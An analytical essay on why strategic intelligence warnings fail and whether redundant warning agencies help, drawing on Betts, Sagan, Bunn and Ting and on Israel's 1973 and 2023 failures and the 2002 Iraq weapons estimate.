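Gat offers a much bleaker record. He lists thirteen attempts to achieve surprise at the start of a war in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and finds that all of them succeeded. Critics have suggested that he overlooks failed attempts, or that attackers wait until their victim is off guard. Gat replies that historians know the century's wars too well to have missed any failed attempts, and that a perfect record is astonishing even if attackers choose their moment. But if an attacker lost surprise and dropped the plan, there was no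 war for Gat to list. His list therefore shows how rarely usable warning reaches a government before an attack that goes ahead, but not how often warning prevents an attack. Gat treats the American warning about Ukraine in 2022 as an exception.

### If the signals are there, why does warning fail?

Wirtz draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals are always somewhere in the intelligence system before a major failure, yet such failures are inevitable. The two claims are compatible because a signal can be lost at any step between collection and action. If accurate signals precede both failures and successes, their presence can't explain why one occurs rather than the other. Wirtz concludes that the outcome depends mainly on whether leaders are receptive to warning.

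One reason some warning failures may be inevitable is a paradox that Handel (1977) described in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*. The riskier an attack looks, the less likely the victim thinks it is, which makes it less risky for the attacker. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because it seemed too improbable, according to Brenner (2026) in *Myth of the AI Oracle*. Wirtz applies the paradox to the Hamas attack of 2023 in *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise*, published in Military Strategy Magazine. Israeli officers had reports of the group's plans and training but judged it incapable of such an ambitious attack.

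Are the signals really always there? Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested this on State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. They collected about 15,700 cables concerning Afghanistan and 45,400 concerning Iran, up to the Soviet invasion and the fall of the Shah's government. After removing duplicates and damaged texts, they used a language model to turn each cable into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then looked for two things:

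- **Unusual cables.** These differed sharply from others sent within the same 90 days, as a lone "signal in the noise" might.
- **Sudden shifts.** These were changes in the average content or variety of a month's cables, which might let an analyst "connect the dots".

Unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period and did not cluster before the crises. Shifts became more frequent as the crises approached but were no larger than earlier ones. Kern and colleagues concluded that indicators are not always available before failures.

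That conclusion goes further than the study's method allows. An unusual cable is not necessarily informative (one that stood out strongly was about dried apricots), and the files leave out most secret intelligence. The study also compared the number of unusual cables in different periods, which can't show whether there were a few accurate warnings. The results do support Wohlstetter's point about noise. Reports of student protests in Iran in 1973 looked much like the early signs of a revolution, and officials were right to ignore them at the time.

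Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, doubts that AI will solve this. AI systems may lack data on the targets that matter most, and adversaries can feed them false information. Unlike a weather forecast, a warning can also change what it predicts, because a government that learns of it may change its plans. Brenner adds that a system trained on the past will tend to dismiss anything new, as CIA analysts did in 1962 when they concluded that the Soviets had not put offensive missiles in Cuba. This last point is weaker, since officials could ask an AI system to look for unprecedented moves, though they would still have to believe its answer.

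### Failures that agencies could have avoided

The political scientist Amy Zegart thinks that calling warning failures inevitable excuses too much. She studied twelve public reports on American intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before September 11, which made 340 recommendations about the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out 35 of them and took no action on 268. She also counted 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI missed a chance to disrupt the September 11 plot.

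Suppose that better handling of each of these 23 opportunities had only a 5 percent chance of stopping the attacks. If the opportunities were independent, the chance that at least one would have worked would be 69 percent. The true figure may be lower because they were not independent: many involved the same two hijackers and the same habits. Even so, this is a strong argument against the claim that nothing could have been done. In Betts's terms, an agency that never searches its own database has an ordinary fault that managers can fix.

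Zegart's explanation of why the agencies failed to adapt is closer to Betts's view than her conclusion is. Agencies resist change from within, presidents and legislators gain little by forcing it on them, and the American system gives opponents many ways to block it. These obstacles last for decades. Because the government ignored most of the recommendations, nobody can know how many would have helped.

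Erik Dahl of the Naval Postgraduate School objects that scholars who study only failures can't tell whether scattered signals or stubborn leaders were also present when warning succeeded. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) therefore examined unsuccessful terrorist plots against the United States. He later joined a project whose data set, described in *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, covers 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017.

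Dahl's book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet would strike and Admiral Nimitz trusted them. It also compares September 11 with a 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks, which the FBI stopped with the help of an informant inside the group. In an interview with START, a terrorism research consortium, Dahl said that success usually comes from better collection, which yields specific information about the planned attack, rather than from a brilliant analyst piecing together scattered clues. He said it also takes leaders who have a good enough relationship with their intelligence staff to listen.

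On this view, Wohlstetter and the 9/11 Commission overestimated what the government already knew. Dahl told START that someone had warned the Federal Aviation Administration before September 11 that terrorists might use airliners as bombs, but the warning persuaded nobody because it lacked solid evidence. In his policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, he argues that more imagination, better strategic intelligence and reorganization will not prevent future disasters. Precise warnings are most likely to come from local and domestic intelligence, which counts against both merging agencies in the capital and adding more analysis centers there.

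Wirtz replies that some precise warnings fail anyway, as Allen's did in 1990. Dahl can answer that success requires receptive leaders as well as precision. But unless someone measures receptivity before the outcome is known, his claim is little more than that warnings work when leaders heed them. Foiled plots may also differ from successful ones. Careless groups are easier to infiltrate, so their carelessness may partly explain why the intelligence was good. And acting against terrorists carries relatively little risk. Police who arrest the wrong suspect face bad publicity and may expose a source, while a government that mobilizes its army by mistake may start a war.

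Betts and Dahl disagree less than their titles suggest. By 2007 Betts thought the main intelligence failure before September 11 was the "insufficient collection of unambiguous information", which is close to Dahl's diagnosis. This view also weakens Betts's 1978 claim that leaders' psychology is the primary cause of major failures. Leaders' psychology explains Stalin's failure in 1941 well, but September 11 only in part. None of these criticisms refutes Betts's claim that no arrangement will eliminate failures, or his warning about side effects. But neither point is a reason to leave a known fault uncorrected.

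### Preparing for surprise

If some warnings will fail, a government can also prepare to limit the damage. Handel advised armies to base their plans, deployments and mobilization on the assumption that no warning would come, and to practice fighting without warning. Although he was pessimistic about preventing surprise, he recommended having several intelligence agencies, competing interpretations and devil's advocates. A government can therefore accept that some warnings will fail and still keep redundancy.

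Preparation is especially valuable when leaders often fail to act on warnings. Suppose, as before, that a single body misses 20 percent of dangers and the leader acts on three in four of its warnings. Suppose also that each danger does $100 billion of harm if the government fails to act and none if it acts. The expected loss is then $40 billion per danger. Halving the body's misses would reduce that loss by $7.5 billion. A defense that halves the harm done when the government fails to act would reduce it by $20 billion, because it also helps when the leader has ignored a warning.

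In the week before the 1973 war, Israel's army raised the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, even though military intelligence still thought an attack unlikely. Gat credits this reinforcement, along with an earlier decision to move a reserve brigade's camp forward, with saving the Golan.

An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that people who believe the intelligence system can be "fixed" will spend too little on other defenses, such as border controls and vaccines against biological attack. Betts concluded more broadly that a government that knows little about events abroad should be less ambitious about controlling them.

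Preparations can also make a warning easier to accept. Wirtz suggests responding to uncertain warnings with small steps, such as a modest change in alert levels, extra surveillance or a public statement to let the attackers know their plan is no longer secret. A leader who would refuse to mobilize on doubtful evidence may agree to these steps.

Betts's problem partly applies to preparation too, because leaders won't pay to prepare for a danger they don't believe in. Israel's army apparently had no plan for a large surprise attack from Gaza in 2023 because it didn't believe in the danger, which is also why it dismissed the signs of one. Measures that help in many kinds of disaster, such as spare hospital capacity and backup communications, are less vulnerable to this mistake because a government can justify them without knowing which warning it will miss.

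## Are several bodies really independent?

How much a government should spend on preparing for surprise depends partly on how much a second or third warning body would add. In the earlier example, three bodies each miss 20 percent of dangers, but all three miss only 0.8 percent if they fail independently. But real bodies may read the same intercepts, hire from the same universities and brief the same president, so a single mistake can mislead them all.

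### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose that half of each body's misses come from one shared cause, such as an enemy deception that fools everybody. In 10 percent of dangers this cause is present and every body misses. In the other 90 percent the bodies fail separately, each with probability *q*. Each body still misses 20 percent overall, so 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, which makes *q* about 0.11. The chance that all *n* bodies miss a danger is then

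0.1 + 0.9*q*ⁿ.

For three bodies this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0014, or about 10.1 percent.

| Bodies, any one of which can trigger a warning | Dangers missed if they fail independently | Dangers missed if half of each body's misses are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 10.0% |

The second body still cuts misses almost in half. The third catches only one more danger in a hundred, and adding more bodies never gets misses below 10 percent. In the earlier cost example, ignoring false alarms, the harm needed to justify a second body rises from $31 billion to $56 billion, and the harm needed to justify a third rises from $156 billion to about $500 billion.

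If a shared cause accounts for only one in twenty of each body's misses, all three bodies miss 1.7 percent of dangers, twice as many as three independent bodies would all miss.

Shared causes also make agreement less informative. When the three bodies were independent, a unanimous alarm was right 98 percent of the time. Suppose that half of each body's false alarms are shared too, as when one false source on Iraq's weapons misled several American agencies. Over the same 10,000 periods, all three bodies then warn correctly of 63 dangers and falsely in about 248 quiet periods, so a unanimous alarm is right only 20 percent of the time. That is not much better than the 14 percent for an alarm from a single body. A president who hears three agencies agree therefore needs to know where each got its evidence.

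### Failures that spread

After September 11, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the plants less secure. He described three ways redundancy can backfire: common-cause failure, shirking and overcompensation.

Sagan's example of a common-cause failure is a jet engine that explodes or catches fire and destroys the others. In an extract in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he assumes that 40 percent of engine failures do this. If each engine failed on 1 flight in 1,000, far more often than real ones do, and a plane could fly on any one engine, a million flights would lead to about 1,000 crashes with one engine, 800 with two, 1,200 with three and 1,600 with four. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis when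 it gave its 777 two engines.

Extra warning bodies cannot make misses caused by an enemy's deception more common, because the deception is there however many bodies a government has. Each extra engine, however, brings a new chance of destroying the rest. Yellman (2006), who thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, makes this distinction between common external causes and failures that cascade from one part to another in *Redundancy in Designs*.

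Aviation has examples of both. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had glided out of the cloud. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), the industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat readings that showed it as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, though each had its own pumps and fluid.

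A false report that reaches every warning body can mislead them all at once. A leak from one body can also harm the others, because an adversary who learns that his messages are being read will change his codes, and every body loses the source. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, so adding bodies can increase misses if they all depend on a source that any of them could expose.

A backup can also cause a false alarm. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. The American radar at Thule, Greenland, covered an important route for Soviet missiles, and headquarters might have mistaken a strike on it for a communications fault. The Air Force therefore kept a B-52 bomber overhead, whose crew could report whether the base was still there. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar,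 headquarters would have lost contact with the base and the bomber at once, which was the sign of an attack that it was watching for.

### Shirking, and Bunn's reply

Unlike engines, people who back each other up know about one another, and may do less because they expect someone else to act. Sagan took his numbers from research on witnesses to crimes. As Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* summarizes it, a lone witness calls the police 75 percent of the time, and each extra witness lowers the chance that any given one will call by 15 percent.

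Sagan applied this to guards by subtracting 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends heavily on this choice. The result changes greatly if each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job, calculated from these rules.

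| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | almost 100% |

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because people with experience of protecting such sites employ large guard forces. Nobody had public data on the true curve. In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, which offers a rough check, adding a second listener multiplied each person's chance of reporting by about 0.73, and each further listener multiplied it by about 0.79. Both figures are lower than either of Bunn's multipliers, but far from Sagan's collapse to zero.

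Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected that a stronger force would be more likely to fight. A larger force can station two people wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. A single traitor is a serious problem if five guards face three attackers, but not if twenty do. Bunn accepted that expanding in a hurry can make guards less effective, because it can lead to fatigue, hasty background checks and less training.

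He also objected to measuring effectiveness without specifying the threat. A few guards who would almost certainly stop three attackers may be almost useless against ten. Similarly, a second warning body may add little to the chance of detecting an army massing in the open but a lot to the chance of detecting a small, well-hidden plot.

Guards are an imperfect comparison for warning offices. Ghaffarzadegan reports that another critic, Apostolakis, doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. A warning office often can do the whole job, so it may find it easier to leave the work to a rival.

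NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004 after workers had apparently installed switches upside down, an error that reviews by more than 100 people had missed. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), design researcher Don Norman suspects that reviewers shirked and suggests that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. But if they all worked from the same faulty drawings, more diligent reviewers might have missed the error too. A joint failure alone does not show whether reviewers shirked or shared a blind spot.

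### Taking more risk because the system seems safe

Overcompensation happens when people offset a gain in safety by taking more risks. Sagan cites research finding that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

He also uses it to explain the *Challenger* launch. The critical joint had two O-rings, the second meant to seal if hot gas burned through the first. Four senior Thiokol managers initially supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had stiffened both. One manager later described in detail how the second ring had reassured them, which is good evidence that the backup mattered. It doesn't rule out the political pressure that Heimann emphasized, since people under pressure to launch would welcome a reason to feel safe.

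A government can make the same mistake with warning. Suppose again that a danger does $100 billion of harm if nobody warns of it and none if somebody does. Officials who think their three bodies are independent expect to lose $0.8 billion per danger, so a defense that halves the harm seems to save only $0.4 billion. If half of each body's misses are shared, the defense saves about $5 billion. Officials who trust the smaller figure may cancel a defense that is well worth its cost.

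### A simulation of all three

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) put Sagan's mechanisms into a computer model. The model, as detailed in an earlier conference version of the paper, starts with eight guards where ten are needed. The public notices the shortfall after a delay, and the government hires more guards until people feel safe. Without any of Sagan's mechanisms, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

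Ghaffarzadegan then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Common-cause failure.** Some guards are infiltrators, and they become more common when the force outgrows managers' ability to supervise it. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching its target. The government responded by hiring more guards, which let in more infiltrators.
- **Shirking.** Each guard's effectiveness falls as the force grows, but never below 55 percent. Security still reached its target, at a higher cost. On the model's numbers, it takes about 17 shirking guards to do the work of ten. Combined with infiltration, shirking made the decline worse, because the government had to hire more people.
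- **Overcompensation.** When people feel safe, administrators open more risky facilities. This did not cause a decline by itself. Over a longer period, though, the facilities multiplied until the system was vulnerable to infiltration, however weak the terrorists had been at the start.

Ghaffarzadegan counted this as support for the first two hypotheses. When supervision grew along with the guard force, the decline disappeared.

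The model's results depend on its assumptions and don't measure how strong the mechanisms are in reality. For example, it makes infiltration twenty times as likely once the force exceeds managers' capacity by 20 percent, and it limits how far shirking can reduce effort. Under Sagan's subtraction rule, which has no such limit, hiring could not have made up for the lost effort. The lesson about supervision seems more reliable. A government that doubles its warning offices without adding people to vet staff and check sources is likely to let in more spies and more false reports.

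### When a second agency makes the first slacken

The original theory of redundancy took each body's reliability as given. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) instead modeled agencies that choose their own effort or policies and whose goals may differ from their political master's. The master chooses only how many agencies to assign to the task.

In a simpler example, an agency catches 80 percent of dangers if it works hard and 50 percent if it coasts. Alone, it gains 30 percentage points by working hard. If a second agency is coasting, the first one's extra effort helps only with the half of dangers that the second would miss, so the gain falls to 15 points. If the second agency is working hard, the gain falls to 6 points. Each agency weighs its gain against the effort required.

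| Cost of hard work, as a share of what the agency thinks a catch is worth | Missed by one agency | Missed by two agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 10% (one works hard, one coasts) |
| 20% | 20% | 25% (both coast) |
| 40% | 50% | 25% (both coast) |

In the middle row, two agencies do worse than one because each leaves the work to the other. In the bottom row, the agency cares so little about the danger that it would do the minimum even alone. Adding a second agency then halves the misses, because neither can reduce its effort further.

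Ting's results follow this pattern. Redundancy can help when the agencies' aims differ from those of the officials they answer to. It helps less if even one agency already wants nearly the same thing as those officials, and several agencies can then be less effective than one. This suggests adding a second body where officials distrust the first one's priorities, and being more careful about adding one where a dedicated agency already does the job well. Wood (2026) argues in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* that diverging aims are normal among the American military services, and that closer oversight has a mixed record at best.

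*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model, gives a condition under which adding members makes a system more reliable. When a member lets its own failure rate rise by 1 percent, the marginal cost of its vigilance must fall by more than 1 percent. A slight relaxation then relieves each member enough that it has little reason to relax further. If the marginal cost falls by less than 1 percent, members relax so much that the larger system fails more often.

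Ting also found that a second agency can be unnecessary if leaders can take the job away from the first. Governments rarely close a warning agency after a failure, so this threat may not be credible. Blanken and Lepore suggest rewarding whichever agency does better when leaders can't judge the work directly. This reward would discourage coasting, but if it went to the first agency to warn, it would also encourage false alarms.

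### What makes bodies more independent

Two offices with different names and addresses can still fail together. Downer recounts how, in 1996, the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup did the same, and the rocket broke apart. A government that wants warning bodies to fail independently can keep five things separate.

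| Kept separate | Shared failure this makes less likely | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | One false report misleads everyone | More satellites, informants or sensors |
| Staff | People with the same training copy one another | Fewer experts in each office |
| Methods | Every office has the same blind spot | Separate development and training |
| Funding | One budget cut weakens every office | Duplicate overhead |
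| Superiors | One official suppresses or slants every report | Slower decisions and more disputes |

Separate sources are probably the most important form of independence, because good analysts using different methods can still all believe the same forged document. They are also often the most expensive form. Blanken and Lepore note that the American military services each run their own motor pool, but all get satellite imagery from one agency, the National Reconnaissance Office. Separate collection also burdens the people who supply the information. Xiong, Wang and colleagues link redundant agencies to higher compliance costs for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*. Hospitals that had to report every outbreak to three health bodies might face a similar burden.

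Giving offices different methods often costs less than giving them different sources. One office might look for unusual troop movements while another asks what the adversary's leaders stand to gain. But if both use the same AI model to sort their files, they may overlook the same documents.

It can be hard to keep the staff of separate organizations independent. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers get around safety rules that hinder their work, for instance by propping open locked doors. Analysts who are forbidden to read a rival organization's conclusions can likewise telephone a friend who works there.

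A government could have one warning body report to the president and another to the legislature, each with its own budget, so a president alone could not silence both or cut both budgets. The legislature's body would need access to secrets, though, and presidents may resist giving that access to an office they don't control.

Independence also conflicts with pooling evidence, because one false report in a shared file can mislead all the bodies. A government can reduce this conflict by labeling each pooled report with its origin, so that three reports from one informant don't look like three confirmations. Some sources are too sensitive to identify even with a code, so labeling won't always be possible.

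A second body also has to stay in working order. Downer describes a rudder control on the Boeing 737 that had a main slide and a rarely used backup. Regulators worried that the backup could fail without anyone noticing, leaving the plane one fault away from disaster. A warning office that nobody consults could likewise decline unnoticed, so it needs regular work or tests.

### Measuring independence

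*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, recommends judging warning signals by their rates of false positives and false negatives. Judging a system of several bodies also requires knowing how often they fail together, which each body's own rates don't show. Engineers can measure this by testing two parts as a single system and counting the joint failures.

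Suppose two warning bodies each miss 20 of 100 test cases. If they are independent, they should have about 4 joint misses, cases that both miss. If half of each body's misses come from a shared cause, they should have about 11. A hundred cases are enough to make that difference fairly clear, but real catastrophes are too rare to show it. Over ten real dangers, independent bodies would have no joint misses 66 percent of the time, and bodies with the shared cause would have none 31 percent of the time, so a record without joint misses would be only weak evidence of independence.

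A government could instead test independence on smaller, more frequent events, such as missile tests, coups and disease outbreaks. Each body would record its forecast, when it made the forecast and where its main evidence came from before seeing anyone else's forecast. Reviewers could then count joint misses and joint false alarms, and check whether they were more common when the bodies relied on the same source. But bodies that fail separately on these events might still fail together when an enemy is trying to deceive them.

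Exercises can test whether bodies are independent by planting false evidence and seeing how many of them it fools. Bunn recommended using exercises to study guards, and recommended that independent teams design them because guards would not readily consider that they might shirk. He also warned that people who know they are being tested may try harder than usual.

To measure shirking, a government could give analysts similar routine questions and tell a randomly chosen half that another office is also working on them. If that half makes more errors, knowing about the backup has reduced their effort. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied the related question of how a person's position in a redundant system affects performance on routine error-checking. Testing analysts on their own work would be better than using a laboratory task, provided their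 bosses did not see the individual scores and punish people for them.

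## Does structure explain the failures? Israel in 1973 and 2023, Iraq in 2002

Tests on analysts can measure how often two bodies fail together, but not how much their arrangement matters when an enemy is hiding a real attack, so most writers study famous failures for that. If structure decides the outcome, governments that organize warning differently should get different results. Israel was badly wrong in 1973, when it left national estimates almost entirely to one body. The United States was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002, when many agencies assessed them, and Israel was badly wrong again in 2023, after it had partly broken up the old monopoly.

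Israel missed real attacks in 1973 and 2023, while American agencies warned in 2002 of Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

### Israel in 1973: a single estimator

Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. on October 6, 1973, which was Yom Kippur. Israel's army depended on reservists, and its plans assumed enough notice to call them up in good order. Aman, the military intelligence directorate, warned that war was coming at about 4:30 that morning, which gave the army nine and a half hours. Aman expected the attack at 6 p.m., four hours after it began.

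Several bodies had collected signs of the attack. According to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*, Aman's research department held a great deal of information from army field intelligence and other organizations. On the night of October 5, Zvi Zamir, head of the foreign intelligence agency Mossad, met an Egyptian source in London who told him war would begin the next day.

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the 1973 war, found that Aman was the only organization in Israel that did intelligence research. Its estimate was therefore the only one that reached the chief of staff, the defense minister, the prime minister and the cabinet.

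The research department believed in what Israelis called "the conception", which held that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep into Israel and disable the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch a full attack without Egypt. Analysts who believed this took the Egyptian buildup for an exercise and the Syrian one for a defensive measure, although neither country had ever massed such large forces at the front. On October 5 their summary still rated war "low probability", or even lower.

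Some people in the system disagreed. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, wrote two papers that week arguing that the Egyptian exercise could be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that many people inside Aman warned of the danger and that its director, Eli Zeira, ignored them. The commission described Zeira as an able and very confident officer who was ready to act as "final arbiter" on intelligence.

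The ministers therefore heard that war was unlikely until the last morning. When Prime Minister Golda Meir received a clear warning, she ordered full mobilization despite the political costs. At least for the final day, that counts against Betts's view that leaders' disbelief is usually the main problem. Zeira, however, called the political leaders "an active partner in the misjudgment" while accepting his own share of the blame, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* notes that the most serious criticism of the commission is that it cleared those leaders.

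How much did the monopoly matter? The commission gave three reasons for the failure of judgment, and none of them is the number of assessing bodies. They were the conception, the misreading of the warning reports, and a promise by Zeira that Aman would always give enough notice for an orderly call-up. The army had trusted that promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone. (Sagan worried that people take more risks when they trust a redundant system. Israel's army did so because it trusted a single body.)

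The commission treated the monopoly as a separate problem that had gravely affected how the government judged the intelligence. I read this as a claim about the ministers more than the analysts. A second assessment agency would not have stopped Aman from being wrong, but it might have given Meir a different answer to compare with Aman's. It might also have made the same mistake, since American agencies missed the war too.

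### What became of the remedies

The commission's four structural proposals, which Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, describes, were meant to create "analytic pluralism":

- The prime minister would get an intelligence adviser from outside the military.
- The Foreign Ministry would have a stronger research unit, responsible for political analysis.
- Aman would confine its research to military questions.
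- Mossad would set up its own analysis unit.

Aman also created its devil's advocate unit on the commission's recommendation, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*.

A committee had already recommended an intelligence adviser and a stronger Foreign Ministry unit in 1963, but the government largely ignored it. Most of the 1974 proposals did not last. Mossad got its research unit, but the Foreign Ministry's was strengthened only briefly. Zamir blamed Aman's resistance and cabinet politics. He said that the foreign and defense ministers did not want the changes to give Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin more power over intelligence, and that Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel.

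In 2004 a parliamentary inquiry proposed giving Mossad responsibility for strategic and political intelligence, and another committee proposed an intelligence staff beside the prime minister and cabinet. Roll concludes that by 2023 Israel had achieved only "partial pluralism", with Aman still at the center.

### Iraq in 2002: many agencies, one conclusion

The American system already had the pluralism the Agranat Commission wanted. In October 2002 its agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Its key judgments were that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons program. A presidential panel, the WMD Commission, investigated the error, and its 2005 report opens with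 a long *Case Study* of Iraq.

The nuclear judgment was based mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. The commission attributed this mistake to poor technical analysis (findings excerpted in OnTheIssues, 2005).

Two agencies had recorded their doubts in the estimate. The Energy Department, whose laboratories know centrifuges well, did not think the tubes were for the nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau relied on Energy's experts and thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets. In a passage quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, the bureau also wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort.

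The Energy Department rejected the main evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. According to the Arms Control Association, a department analyst told the commission that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before the war. This resembles the herding that Garicano and Posner described, except that the department accepted the majority's conclusion even though its own analysts knew the evidence was weak.

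A reader who counted agencies would also have misjudged the dispute. Suppose six agencies are each right 80 percent of the time, both answers are equally likely at the start, and the agencies split four to two. If all six judged independently, the majority would be right 94 percent of the time. But if the four share one reading of the evidence and the two share another, there are only two independent judgments, and the chance falls to 50 percent. A president would then do better to ask which side understood centrifuges than to count agencies.

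### Curveball

The judgment on biological weapons depended heavily on false reports from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for making them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency passed his reports to the other agencies, but its human intelligence service had not even tried to validate them, the commission found. According to the findings reprinted by OnTheIssues, signs of trouble appeared well before the estimate, but analysts resisted anything that might discredit him.

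The State and Energy dissents did not help with Curveball's reports, because they concerned the nuclear program. Several agencies examined his reports, but this gave no protection against his lies because none of them had questioned him.

Before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, a CIA officer telephoned the agency's director, George Tenet, and warned him not to rely on Curveball. The officer recalled that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Tenet and his deputy told the commission they did not remember any such warning. James Pavitt, who ran the agency's spies, knew of problems in handling Curveball but did not know he was the main source for the biological weapons claims. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'* recounts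 the commission's finding that nobody told Powell that Curveball was unreliable.

This part of the case favors consolidating the evidence. Pavitt knew something about the source's weakness but not how important he was. The analysts did know, but they resisted hearing about the weakness. An official with access to both files and a duty to compare them might have seen how much depended on one man.

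The leaders heard more about the tubes. Carl Ford, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, told administration officials that Iraq might not have restarted its nuclear program. According to The New York Times, Tenet said he had told the White House that the nuclear case was weaker than the chemical and biological ones, and that "alternative views were shared" about the tubes after the agencies drafted the estimate. But senior officials had spoken publicly in September 2002 as if nobody disagreed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). The institute says several government analysts felt pressured not to contradict them in public.

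The WMD Commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but it did find an environment that "did not encourage skepticism". The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) still asked whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard, noting that the same agencies had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates between 1998 and 2001.

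The agencies and their procedures had changed little by October 2002, yet their judgments had become much more alarming. This is the best evidence from this case about structure, and it shows that structure alone cannot explain the error. Politics is one possible explanation, but there are others. UN inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, the evidence had grown older, and after September 11 analysts had reason to fear a miss more than a false alarm. The estimate was also rushed. Some of its contributors later said that more time would have improved the wording, but many of them thought it would not have changed their main conclusions.

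### Israel in 2023: two agencies and a devil's advocate

On October 7, 2023, about 5,000 attackers from Gaza crossed into Israel and killed more than 1,160 people in a day. The worst case Southern Command had considered was about 70 attackers crossing at two points, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.

Aman now shared responsibility for analyzing Gaza with Shin Bet, the domestic security service. It still had its devil's advocate unit, though by then only a handful of people worked there. Both organizations also had the most important clue, a Hamas plan for a large raid that Israelis called "Jericho Wall".

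Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence* (2025), an account of Shin Bet's own inquiry, reports that versions of the plan reached the service in 2018 and 2022. Shin Bet never adopted the plan as a reference scenario (a threat that guides planning and collection), so it did not connect it with weak signs that appeared in the summer of 2023. The army also had the plan, and a senior officer ordered preparations based on it in July 2022, but none followed. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began, although he had earlier headed both Aman and Southern Command.

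Several people did dissent. In May 2023, Southern Command's intelligence officer warned that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Aman, was paying too little attention to Gaza. A sergeant in that unit, known publicly as "V", later wrote to senior officers that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", as quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Soldiers watching the border had also reported suspicious activity.

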